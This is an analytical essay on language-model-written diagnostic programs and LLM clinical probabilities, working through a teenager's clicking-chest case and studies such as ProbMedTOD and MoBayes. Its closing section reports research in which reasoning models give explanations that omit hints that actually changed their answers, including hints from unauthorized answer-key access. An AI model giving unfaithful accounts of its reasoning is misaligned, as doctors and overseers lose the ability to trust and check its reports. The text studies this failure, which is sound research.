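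A language model might be able to read the code for these errors instead of a person. When Xu and colleagues asked language models to repair programs with visible errors, all but the weakest models fixed nearly every one, whatever feedback they received, even when the prompt said only that the program might be wrong and asked for a corrected version. A hospital could reasonably have a second language model check for slashes, mismatched labels and backward dependencies before a doctor opens the code, so that the doctor could concentrate on the medicine.

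The experiment used ordinary statistical programs, though, so it didn't test the medical knowledge needed to spot a missing link between exercise and heart attacks. Every program also contained an error, so the high repair rate doesn't show how often a language model would "correct" a diagnostic program that had no errors.

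## Errors that remain after the code has been read

Sean's program can still be badly wrong after an auditor has fixed every error visible in the code, so that the labels match, the `condition` lines run, and each symptom depends on the ailment. Xu and colleagues call an error code-invisible if the program is a standard version of what someone asked for but doesn't fit the data.

The example program about Marie may contain an error that reading the code can't reveal. It draws a fatigue score from a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and counts a score above 30 as extreme. With this curve, about 2% of patients with an unlisted ailment would score above 30. If real scores had more extreme values, as in a common alternative to the bell curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), about 7% would. The line looks fine because the bell curve is the usual choice.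 Finding out that it's wrong would require scores from many patients, which a program written for one patient doesn't include.

### A disease missing from the list

If someone deletes pneumothorax from Sean's program, along with its weight and its part of the line for the noise, the rest still runs:

| Condition | Original program | Pneumothorax deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.03% | 0.05% |
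| Pneumothorax | 30% | Not listed |
| Sports injury | 67% | 95% |
| Other | 3% | 5% |

Six of the ten programs that ran for this case left out pneumothorax. The omission changes none of the remaining lines, and the probabilities still add up to 100%. Rejection sampling keeps about 10% of the simulated patients instead of 14%, a difference that a reader is unlikely to notice. But the probability of a sports injury rises to 95%, and a doctor who sees that might send Sean home with painkillers.

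The "other" category is supposed to cover diseases missing from the list. Its probability would have reached 33% if it had taken over pneumothorax's weight and 90% chance of causing the noise. It reached only 5% because the language model gave unlisted diseases as a group a 1% chance of causing the noise. Pneumothorax alone would raise that average to 9%, but 1% sounds reasonable because most diseases in the group don't cause the noise. Even with a correct 33% for "other", the doctor couldn't tell from it which test to order.

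The original program's list leaves out some causes of a clicking chest, though it includes pneumothorax, which may reassure a reader who knows about that condition. *Exercise-induced pneumomediastinum* (Tobushi, Hosokawa and colleagues, 2015) describes a 12-year-old boy with chest pain after diving into a swimming pool. His doctors heard a crunching sound in time with his heartbeat and found pneumomediastinum, which is air in the space around the heart. He recovered after a week's rest, but a torn esophagus can also cause the condition, and doctors need to rule that out early. *Spontaneous Pneumomediastinum from Running Sprints* reports the same condition in a 15-year-old on his first day of American football practice, a patient much like Sean.

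According to *Noisy pneumothorax. Clicking pneumothorax mimicking pericarditis* (1993), doctors usually attribute a clicking sound over the heart to pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around it. A rib can also click, as *Surgical resolution of chronic thoracic pain stemming from a rare osteo-muscular conflict* explains. Sean's program might count a slipping rib as a sports injury, but it has to count pericarditis and pneumomediastinum as "other". An auditor who looked for pneumothorax and found it could easily stop without checking for these other causes.

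### A plausible prior for an unknown population

The language model gave Sean a weight of 0.01 for pneumothorax. If it had used the non-athlete's weight, 0.001, the probability of pneumothorax after the noise would have been 4% instead of 30%, and either weight would look plausible to someone reading the code.

The comment beside them, "somewhat rare", fits both. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots, all now old, to turn words like "rare" into numbers. On average, the chatbots took "rare" to mean about 4%. People in earlier studies took it to mean about 10%, but in European Commission guidance on drug side effects it means 0.01% to 0.1%. A prior of 1% will seem low enough to someone who takes "rare" to mean 4% or 10%.

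Published figures are much lower than the program's 0.01, which is equivalent to 1,000 per 100,000. *Spontaneous pneumothorax* (Noppen, 2010) reports 7.4 to 18 new cases a year per 100,000 males without known lung disease. *Trends in pneumothorax mortality in England (2004–2023)* gives 17 to 24 per 100,000 men for all spontaneous cases, with a first peak between the ages of 15 and 34. The program's value is more than 40 times the highest of these figures. Collins and colleagues cite Noppen's review when they call the condition rare, but MedMSA has no step for looking up such figures.

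The review also gives some reason to doubt the tenfold increase for athletes. It lists male sex, smoking and a tall, thin build as risk factors, and notes that the condition typically begins at rest, contrary to popular belief. Athletes might still have a higher rate, since many are tall and thin, but the published code has no line for height, sex or smoking.

The figure of 0.01 is far too high for teenagers in general, but Sean has gone to a doctor with chest pain, and pneumothorax is much more common among such patients. *Analysis of the clinical features of chest pain in adolescents and children* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 243 patients aged 8 to 17 who came to a hospital in Xinjiang with chest pain that didn't follow an injury. Two of them (0.8%) had a pneumothorax. *Chest pain in pediatric patients in the emergency department* (Alsabri, Elshanbary and colleagues, 2024) reviews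 11 studies, including one from Taiwan in which 3 of 103 children (2.9%) had a pneumothorax.

The next table changes only the figure for pneumothorax and leaves the rest of Sean's program alone:

| Source of the figure | Pneumothorax before the noise | After the noise |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 4.8% | 30% |
| Males in general, over a year (Noppen's upper figure) | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Young chest pain patients in Xinjiang (Guo and colleagues) | 0.8% | 7% |
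| Children with chest pain in Taiwan (Alsabri and colleagues) | 2.9% | 20% |

The code doesn't state which population it describes. The test `is_teenager(patient)` could refer to all teenagers or only to those who see a doctor. The code also doesn't state the period, which matters because 18 cases per 100,000 males in a year is about one in two million on a given day. If the figure came from chest pain patients, the program's `condition` line for chest pain would count the pain as evidence twice.

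The prior for a sports injury is just as uncertain. In the studies that Alsabri and colleagues review, muscle and bone problems explain about 7% of children's chest pain in Taiwan and 69% in one Italian hospital. If the program used the Taiwanese figures for both sports injury and pneumothorax, the probability of pneumothorax after the noise would be 54%. Guo and colleagues excluded patients with injuries, so their study can't supply a prior for sports injuries. A program could take each prior from a good study and still be wrong because the studies covered different patients.

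The 90% chance that a pneumothorax makes the noise may also be too high. *A Rare Presentation of Asymptomatic Spontaneous Pneumomediastinum* describes a crunch or click over the heart as the characteristic sign of pneumomediastinum, yet doctors hear it in only about 12% of cases. If it were equally uncommon in pneumothorax, Sean's probability of pneumothorax would fall from 30% to 5%. A sign can point strongly to a disease and still be absent in most people who have it. A doctor who remembers the noise from a textbook may therefore accept the 90% without questioning it.

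### One ailment at a time

The program draws exactly one ailment for each simulated patient. In the prose sketch, this assumption "simplifies the diagnosis", which makes it sound harmless.

A hard tackle could injure Sean's rib and also cause a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but the program draws only one ailment, so it treats the two as competing explanations. If a doctor finds a bruise on his ribs and adds it as a finding that occurs in 50% of sports injuries and 5% of the other ailments, the probability of pneumothorax drops from 30% to 4%, even though such a bruise is a good reason to check for one. Someone reading the new line will find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the line that draws the ailment.

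The language model may have copied this structure. Collins and colleagues call the program about Marie a noisy-OR example, but it also draws a single ailment from a list. A true noisy-OR allows several ailments at once.

A second assumption is that findings are independent among patients with the same ailment. The program makes this assumption if chest pain and lightheadedness each depend only on the ailment, as the noise does. Suppose 10% of patients in the "other" group have chest pain and 10% feel lightheaded. The program would expect 1% to have both. But this group includes panic attacks, which can cause both at once, so the true share could be close to 10%. The program would then underestimate how well "other" explains Sean's symptoms by up to a factor of ten. Checking the two 10% figures against good studies would not reveal the error, because both figures could be correct.

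### What a true-or-false "clicking" leaves out

MedMSA turns each sentence about the patient into a `condition` statement before choosing any diseases, so the language model has to select which details to keep without a list of the diseases they might distinguish.

For example, Sean's program would use the same statement, that the patient has a clicking noise in his chest, for three noises that occur in different circumstances. *Post-operative Hamman's sign* (DiBianco, Nair and Williams, 2015) describes a 36-year-old man whose scan showed air around his left lung. When he lay on his left side, he and his wife could hear a rhythmic clicking from his upper body. The swimmer's crunching kept time with his heart. A slipping rib may click when the patient bends or twists.

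The lost detail could change the diagnosis. Suppose, using invented figures, that the noise keeps time with the heartbeat in 80% of cases caused by a pneumothorax and in 2% of cases with another cause. If Sean were asked whether his noise does this, a yes would raise the probability of pneumothorax from 30% to 94%, and a no would lower it to 8%.

The variable `has_chest_pain` loses information in the same way. Noppen reports that almost all patients whose lung collapses without an underlying disease feel sudden pain on the affected side, but the variable doesn't record how suddenly the pain began or which side it is on. In Marie's program, a week in Paris and a week in a city with a cholera outbreak would both count as recent international travel.

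An auditor who checks each finding against the code will see that it accounts for the noise and the pain. To notice what is missing, the auditor has to compare the code with what the patient said. If the language model received only a doctor's summary, the summary may already have left out the missing detail.

### Between the programs and the answer

MedMSA also makes choices that don't appear in any finished program, such as which drafts to keep. If a rejected prose sketch mentioned pneumomediastinum, a reader of the final code wouldn't know. The same language model writes and scores the drafts, so it may well give a high score to a draft that shares its gaps in knowledge.

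The 90-second limit for starting inference can favor some medical assumptions over others. If the language model had made the noise ten times rarer for all four ailments, Sean's probabilities would be the same, because only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. But rejection sampling would need about ten times as many simulated patients to find one with the noise. A program with realistic figures for a rare sign could therefore run out of time, while one with inflated figures meets the limit.

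Then MedMSA pools the programs with equal weight. Suppose four out of ten programs give pneumothorax a 30% probability and the other six omit it:

(4 × 30% + 6 × 0%) / 10 = 12%

No single program gives the 12% that the doctor sees, so an auditor could read all ten and agree with the arithmetic in each without finding that number. The 12% combines how likely pneumothorax is for a patient like Sean with how often the language model includes it in a program. Another ten programs could therefore give a different figure even if nothing about Sean changed. If each new program has a 40% chance of including the disease, the new pooled figure would fall between 6% and 18% about nine times in ten.

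Collins and colleagues call their pooling naive and suggest giving more weight to programs that score well during synthesis. The standard Bayesian method would instead weight each program by how well it predicted Sean's symptoms. This would raise the pooled figure only from 12% to 14%, because the noise has a probability of 14% in the programs that include pneumothorax and 10.5% in those that don't. One patient's symptoms are too little evidence to show which program is better.

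The difference between 12% and 30% may not matter when the next test is a chest X-ray, which is quick and confirms most cases. It would matter more if the test were invasive or had a long queue.

Merging disease names can change the answer again. Under the prompt for this step, the language model should combine only true synonyms and keep "respiratory illness" apart from "pneumonia". This prevents false matches, but it can split probability between a broad category and a disease that belongs to it. If half the programs gave "sports injury" 60% and the other half gave "rib fracture" 60%, the final list would show two entries of 30%. As with the anxiety entries that the researchers merged by hand, a reader could not see this choice in any program's code. Collins and colleagues' charts then show only the ten most probable conditions for each case, so they could omit a dangerous disease with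 a low pooled probability.

### How supporters could respond

Some of these faults have fairly simple remedies. For instance, the language model could look up numbers where it can instead of inventing them. Collins and colleagues suggest connecting MedMSA to outside databases, such as electronic health records. Suppose the line for pneumothorax cited 2 cases among 243 young people with chest pain that didn't follow an injury. The program would then use a measured number, and a doctor could object that Sean may have had an injury.

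The measured rate would still be uncertain. Two cases in 243 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 2.9%, which gives a probability of pneumothorax between 1% and 20% given the clicking noise. Looking up priors also wouldn't help with a disease that the program leaves out, because the language model wouldn't look up its rate. Searching for all the causes of a clicking chest might help Sean more than a better prior would.

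Comparing many programs is a good defense against omissions. If each program independently has a 40% chance of including pneumothorax, the chance that all ten leave it out is about 0.6%. But the doctor has to see the comparison. A doctor who sees "30% in four programs, absent from six" can ask why six programs left the diagnosis out, which the average of 12% wouldn't reveal. Showing the separate results would also solve much of the pooling problem, and the system could keep the rejected drafts and the list of merged names for anyone to check.

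Comparing the programs can't reveal a mistake they all share, and they may share mistakes because one language model wrote them all by imitating the same examples. Marie's program and Sean's both give "other" a weight of 0.1. The language model may have copied the number instead of estimating it for Sean. If it did this in every program, their agreement would look like confirmation that the number is right.

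A doctor can also vary the uncertain values. Raising the weight for pneumothorax from 0.001 to 0.02 moves its probability after the noise from 4% to 46%, so the diagnosis depends on a number that nobody has checked. Varying the weight doesn't show which value is right, and the result depends on the range chosen. A seemingly generous range of 0.005 to 0.02 would exclude the figure from Xinjiang, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0017. Someone could test the structure similarly by rerunning the program with two ailments allowed, but only after noticing that the original allows just one.

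None of this would recover what the translation into code lost. Somebody has to go back to Sean for that. Collins and colleagues propose using the program to choose the next question by calculating which answer would be most informative. But if the program represents the noise only as true or false, it can't represent when the noise occurs, so it would never choose a question about timing. A doctor might think to ask, especially if Sean's own words appeared next to the code.

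## Whether models built by language models are accurate and calibrated

A doctor who cannot check every assumption in a program might still rely on its probabilities if similar programs had a good record. Formal inference is calibrated "by design", as Collins and colleagues put it, only when the program's assumptions match its patients. One common mistake tends to make the probabilities too extreme.

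### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a disease has a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a fever is five times as likely in patients with the disease as in everyone else. A fever raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. If the program has one line for "fever" and another for "temperature of 39°C", and treats them as independent findings, it multiplies the odds by five twice and gets 25 to 9, or 74%. Of every 100 patients to whom the program gave 74% this way, only about 36 would have the disease.

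Double counting an absent finding has the opposite effect and makes the probability too low. If the absence of fever divides the odds by five, the probability should fall from 10% to 2.2%, but counting that absence twice lowers it to 0.4%. Double counting therefore makes a program overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

Few findings overlap as completely as these two. Cough and phlegm, for example, overlap only partly, so the right multiplier for the pair is between counting one of them and counting both in full, and someone has to estimate it. Many diagnostic models avoid estimating it by assuming that findings are independent among patients with the same disease, an approach called naive Bayes.

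*Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well naive Bayes does when its only data are word counts, on 719 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question asked for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o picked out five short phrases from each case. A program then counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a huge collection of text and how often it appeared near each phrase, and used these counts in place of priors and likelihoods.

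One sample patient has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The five phrases included "muscle weakness", "difficulty climbing stairs" and "diminished motor strength", which are largely the same finding. The program chose the right disease, but counting the same finding more than once should generally make the probability of its first choice too high. In 27% of the questions, the program gave its first choice a probability above 99%, but only 59% of those choices were correct. Double counting is probably not the only cause, because how often two phrases appear together in text is a poor guide to how often they occur together in patients.

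Overall, counting got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. In another comparison, counting scored 44.5% and the much larger LLaMA 65B scored 47.0%. Both language models are old and weak, so these results are little evidence of how counting compares with current models. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), for example, GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of 172 rheumatology exam questions correctly.

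The ties also don't show that language models diagnose by counting words. Word counting and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, not far above the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Jia and colleagues did slightly better by combining the two methods.

Language models that answer directly can double count evidence as well. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top mark for updating beliefs only to responses that neither double count evidence nor neglect base rates. A reader can at least check a program for two lines that describe the same thing.

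### How Gemini 3.8 Flash built a diagnostic network

In *ProbMedTOD* (November 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fairly light Google model, built a whole diagnostic network for each dataset. The paper tests these networks first on their own and then as aids to other language models.

The language model began with a small set of patient cases, 144 for the largest network, and listed the symptoms and risk factors in them. It merged synonyms such as "wheeze" and "wheezing" and dropped entries too vague to help, such as "feeling unwell". It then searched for a reference page on each disease from sources such as the NHS, and linked the disease to the symptoms and risk factors that the page supported. It estimated the probability for every link from its own knowledge, because 144 patients with 49 diseases are far too few to estimate the probabilities by counting cases.

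The largest network has 49 diseases, 104 symptoms, 70 risk factors and 839 links, and it cost $16.28 to build. INTERNIST-I took about 15 person-years to build, although it covered far more of medicine.

Like QMR-DT, the network uses the noisy-OR to calculate how likely a symptom is. The developers set the chance that a symptom appears without a linked disease to 0.1% for every symptom. A second noisy-OR links risk factors to diseases:

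P(disease | risk factors) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

Here p is the baseline probability of the disease, and each of the patient's risk factors has a strength r. With a baseline of 1% and one risk factor of strength 4%, the patient's probability of having the disease is 1 − (0.99 × 0.96), or about 5%.

To keep the calculation fast, the system assumes that the patient has exactly one of the diseases. The calculation is again naive Bayes. It starts with each disease's probability given the risk factors, then multiplies by the probability of having each symptom the patient reports and of lacking each symptom the patient denies. In one sample interview, a patient has a cough and has been coughing up blood. The network multiplies the probabilities of these two symptoms as if they were independent, although anyone who coughs up blood also has a cough.

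The developers tested the system on three sets of patients. The first has 882 synthetic patients from DDXPlus, generated from a proprietary medical knowledge base. The other two come from real hospital discharge notes. One has 197 patients with one of 17 lung or heart-related conditions, and the other has 599 patients with one of four abdominal diseases.

Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, played each patient by reading the case and answering questions about it. When asked about something the case didn't mention, the simulated patient said no. A noisier version sometimes guessed or expressed uncertainty, as real patients do. After the interview, the system ranked the likely diagnoses.

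### What the network added

The main measure is the mean reciprocal rank. Each case scores 1 if the correct diagnosis is first on the list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the scores are averaged over all cases. The network alone scored 0.53 when given the evidence recorded in each DDXPlus case. A random ordering of the diseases scored 0.09, so the network clearly encoded some medical knowledge. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which built the network, scored 0.78 when it interviewed the patients and diagnosed them itself. Its first choice was correct in 70% of cases, compared with 38% for the network.

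The network received the evidence, while Gemini had to ask for it, which is usually harder. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), GPT-5.5 had to request each piece of information and made the right diagnosis in 33% of cases after three requests. When it instead saw the whole case, picked the three most useful facts and diagnosed from those, it was right in 74%. However, the network could use only findings that matched its own list, while Gemini could use anything the patient said. The gap between 0.53 and 0.78 therefore does not exactly measure how writing a network affects accuracy, but it gives no reason to think that doing so made Gemini's medical knowledge more accurate.

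The developers then let language models of various sizes consult the network during the interview and again when making the diagnosis:

| Model conducting the interview | DDXPlus, alone | DDXPlus, with network | Lung set, alone | Lung set, with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
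| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 122B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The three smallest models gained 0.04 to 0.11. That could help a clinic that runs a small model on its own computers to keep patient data private. The larger models gained little or nothing, and on the abdominal cases Gemini's first choice was correct 75% of the time with the network, down from 79% without it.

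Omissions from the network's list of diagnoses explain most of this. The final list contained the correct diagnosis for 78% of the DDXPlus patients whom Gemini interviewed. Gemini's score rose by 0.05 for these patients and fell by 0.23 for the others, for a small loss overall. Qwen3 4B gained 0.21 when the list contained the correct diagnosis and lost 0.17 when it didn't. A list that includes the correct diagnosis helps a weak model much more than a strong one, because the strong model would have identified most of the diseases anyway.

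*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for formal inference. The language model only translates between the patient's words and a table of probabilities. A Bayesian module chooses the questions, updates the posterior and decides when to stop or to give no diagnosis. Cheap language models with this module beat larger models from the same family working alone.

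The module had an advantage in two of the tests, though, because their design made its assumptions close to true. For DDXPlus, Kesmen and colleagues built the table using about a million records from the same synthetic source as the test patients. For the other test, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 supplied the table, and the patients were simulated from it.

A third test, with 100 simulated consultations based on licensing-exam questions, provides stronger evidence. A small language model wrote the table, and the patients did not come from it. The system still beat earlier dialogue systems that used the same small model, although it was given the benchmark's list of diseases. This result and the gains for small models in *ProbMedTOD* are decent evidence that a weak language model can diagnose better by filling in a table once than by reasoning through each case. It is much less clear whether this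 is true of the strongest models.

### Overconfidence and rescaling

*ProbMedTOD* also evaluates the network's probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of the top diagnosis and the outcome, which is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and giving every top diagnosis a 50% chance would score 0.25. The network scored 0.39 on DDXPlus and 0.44 on the lung set, so its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though its rankings were useful.

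They corrected this with temperature scaling, which pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. T is a single number fitted to cases with known diagnoses. A T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the fitted values were about 5 for DDXPlus and 7 for the lung set. With a T of 5, posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1% become 49%, 31% and 20%.

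After this, the scores improved to 0.22 and 0.18. That sounds like a success, but it helps to compare them with a much simpler system. The network's first choice was right in 38% of DDXPlus cases and 27% of lung cases. A system that gave the first choice the same probability for every patient, 38% or 27%, would score almost as well:

| Patients | Raw network | After rescaling | Same probability for everyone |
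|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Lung set | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

So the rescaled probabilities are about right on average, but they do little to separate patients whose diagnosis is probably correct from those whose diagnosis is probably wrong, which is mainly what a doctor needs them for.

Rescaling also can't repair the reasoning behind a particular answer. It leaves the order of the diseases unchanged, so a disease ranked first because of double counting stays first. In the fever example, the program gives the disease a probability of 74% when the correct figure is 36%. Temperature scaling can lower the 74% toward 50% but never below it, however large T is, because that would reverse the order of "disease" and "no disease".

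A hospital also needs solved cases to choose T. A program written for one patient comes with none, but the hospital could run a whole pipeline like MedMSA on old cases and fit one T for all its programs. The doctor would then see a rescaled figure that does not appear in the program, which loses part of the benefit of readable code.

### Missing links and wrong numbers

The developers built a second network from the million patient records available with DDXPlus and compared the two to find out where the first went wrong. They measured the difference between the networks' probabilities with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

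For the links between diseases and symptoms, Gemini's estimates had an average divergence of 0.38, compared with 0.50 for numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and 0.41 for numbers drawn from a fitted bell curve. The bell curve does not depend on which disease or symptom a number describes, so one might expect a model trained on much of the medical literature to beat it by more than 0.03. The result is therefore only weak support for the estimates, though the developers see it as support. However, the patients in DDXPlus are synthetic, so an estimate could differ from the records and still be right about real people.

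They then replaced parts of Gemini's network with parts of the one built from records, and measured how well two small language models diagnosed with its help:

| What came from the patient records | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| The list of symptoms and risk factors | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The list and the links | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The list, the links and the probabilities | 0.70 | 0.71 |

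Better links raised the scores by 0.12 to 0.13, and better probabilities then added only 0.03 to 0.05 more. The sizes of these gains may depend on the order of replacement, since nobody tested better probabilities with Gemini's original links. Even with everything replaced, the small models scored below the 0.78 that Gemini achieved without a network.

Missing links may do so much damage because the network gives a symptom only a 0.1% chance of occurring without a linked disease. Suppose fatigue occurs in 50% of patients with one disease and 25% of patients with another. Fatigue should then favor the first disease by 2 to 1. But if the second disease's reference page doesn't mention fatigue, the network has no link for it and uses 0.1% instead of 25%, so fatigue favors the first disease by about 500 to 1. Errors in estimated probabilities are rarely that large. Missing links could also explain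 some of the overconfidence, since one ordinary symptom can almost rule out the correct disease.

Someone auditing a program may do better to check first which diseases in it could cause each of the patient's findings, because a missing cause can matter more than several bad estimates. A doctor can then compare each number in the program with a published figure.

### Blending a model's estimate with patient counts

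A larger study gave language models the correct links and tested only the probabilities they supplied. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) collected 80 published Bayesian networks from fields including medicine, engineering and business. They removed the probabilities and asked language models questions to fill them in, such as how likely lung cancer is in someone who smokes. They compared the answers with the published values.

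The best method was to ask the model about each possible outcome separately and rescale the answers to add up to 100%. Estimates from most models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were closer to the published values than a uniform table, which gives every outcome the same probability. A uniform table is easy to beat, since it gives every smoker a 50% chance of lung cancer. Reasoning models did worse than comparable models that don't reason at length. The worst method used the probability of the model's next word being "true" instead of asking for an estimate, and it did worse than random numbers.

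The medical networks were among the more encouraging cases. GPT-4o came closest to the published values, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most models beat the uniform table even without an explanation of the variables. But all of these models are now old, and the networks may have been in their training data. Some of the published values also came from experts' judgments rather than patient data. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating a uniform table doesn't make a model fit for healthcare, and they recommend treating its estimates as a starting point.

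They also show how to improve on the starting point with a few real patients:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's estimate, n is the number of patients counted, c is the number of those patients who had the disease or finding, and α is the weight given to the estimate, measured in patients. Suppose a model estimates that a disease affects 30% of a clinic's patients, and the clinic gives this estimate the weight of 10 patients. The clinic then finds 4 cases among 40 patients. The blended figure is (3 + 4) / (10 + 40), or 14%. If the clinic found 40 cases among 400 patients, the result would be 10.5%, and the model's estimate would hardly affect it.

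On nine classification tasks with 10 training examples each, blending raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 in one type of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 in another. With all the training data, it made no significant difference.

The right value for α depends on how good the model is. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates from six leading models were about as informative as five real observations. At that weight, the clinic's figure would be 12%. The formula would also have helped Sean, whose program gave pneumothorax a prior of 4.8%. Two of the 243 young chest pain patients in Xinjiang had a pneumothorax. If the program's figure counts as five patients, the blended prior is 0.9%. A doctor can use the formula to combine a model's guess with a hospital's records, provided the patients in the records resemble the one being diagnosed.

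Language models are also poor at judging how far off their estimates might be. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate figures such as the percentage of Americans with a certain condition, and to give a range they were 95% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

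This affects testing a program by varying its uncertain numbers. If the language model that wrote the program also picks the ranges, they will usually be too narrow, and the diagnosis will look more secure than it is. Hobor and colleagues fixed most of the problem by checking each model against questions with known answers and widening its ranges to match, typically by a factor of two to five.

The estimates were often too low for common conditions. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Letting them search the web made two of the more accurate models worse. This is only weak evidence against looking up a program's priors to correct them, because the experiment was small and asked for statistics that no publication states directly. Looking up a published rate for pneumothorax should be easier.

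### Probabilities from current models

If a current language model's own probabilities are good enough, a hospital has less need of a program to calculate them. The study by Madrid-García and colleagues, from October 2026, includes a direct test. They gave several models descriptions of patients with rheumatic diseases or similar conditions, along with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In 52 cases, the correct diagnosis was among the options:

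| Model | Correct | Average probability of chosen diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 70% |
| Jev | 50% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 61% |

GPT-6 Sol was only slightly overconfident. It gave 23 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and all 23 were correct, so its probabilities could be used to identify patients whose diagnosis was safe to rely on, unlike the rescaled ones from Gemini's network. But with so few cases, the true accuracy of such answers could be as low as 86%. The model may also have seen most of the descriptions in training, because they were published case reports.

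Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. Jev, a small model that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, was almost perfectly calibrated on the exam questions, where it was right about 92% of the time and gave its answers an average probability of 92%. On the patient descriptions, it was overconfident by 16 percentage points, which a hospital that tested it only on exam questions would have missed.

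In another 18 cases, none of the listed diagnoses was correct. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in those cases, and GPT-6 Luna chose it four times. Sean's program failed in much the same way, giving "other" only 5% after pneumothorax was deleted. Neither formal inference nor a much stronger language model prevents this failure.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports that even the most accurate models made psychiatric diagnoses before they had enough information. Instructing them to be more careful mostly made them withhold diagnoses too often instead.

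None of these studies compares the two approaches fairly. *ProbMedTOD* gives Brier scores for the network but not for Gemini's own probabilities, and the rheumatology study includes no programs. A fair test would have one strong model assess the same patients both directly and by writing programs, then compare both sets of probabilities with the final diagnoses. It should include patients whose disease is missing from the list, since both approaches have done badly on them.

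## Whether a language model's written reasoning already serves the purpose

A chatbot can explain its diagnosis in a few paragraphs of English, and most doctors would rather read that explanation than a program. If the explanation reliably exposed the model's mistakes, a program would add work but little benefit.

Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can help readers spot wrong diagnoses. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues had GPT-4 reason through exam-style cases as doctors do, then checked 100 of its explanations. They found false logic in 65% of the explanations for wrong diagnoses and in 18% of those for right ones. With its best prompts, GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time. At that rate, a diagnosis has about a 50% chance of being wrong if its explanation contains a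 logic error, and an 11% chance if it doesn't.

One prompt for Bayesian reasoning included worked examples for GPT-4 to imitate. In an example about Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack, the prior is 0.01%, and the probability rises to 5% and then 10% as findings are added. The example then gives a posterior of 55% for a heart attack instead, but concludes that the patient most likely has Dressler syndrome. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion because the conclusion isn't calculated from the numbers, whereas in a program, mixing up the two diseases would change the answer.

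Savage and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnoses in some other way and then explained them in the requested style. If so, an explanation could be free of errors and still not describe how the model reached its answer.

### How researchers test an explanation

The usual test changes the question and checks whether the explanation accounts for the effect. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers count how often this happens:

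faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a doctor shouldn't take an explanation's length as a sign that it is faithful.

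Both models are old now. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer, and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% this time. The hints were more explicit than in the earlier study, the judge probably counted acknowledgments more generously, and the model itself may have changed. Because the rate depends so much on the setup, a single figure is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a clinic.

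The models acknowledged 79% of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 54% of those from the professor. The professor's hints are more like what happens in medicine, where a referral letter often names the disease that another doctor suspects.

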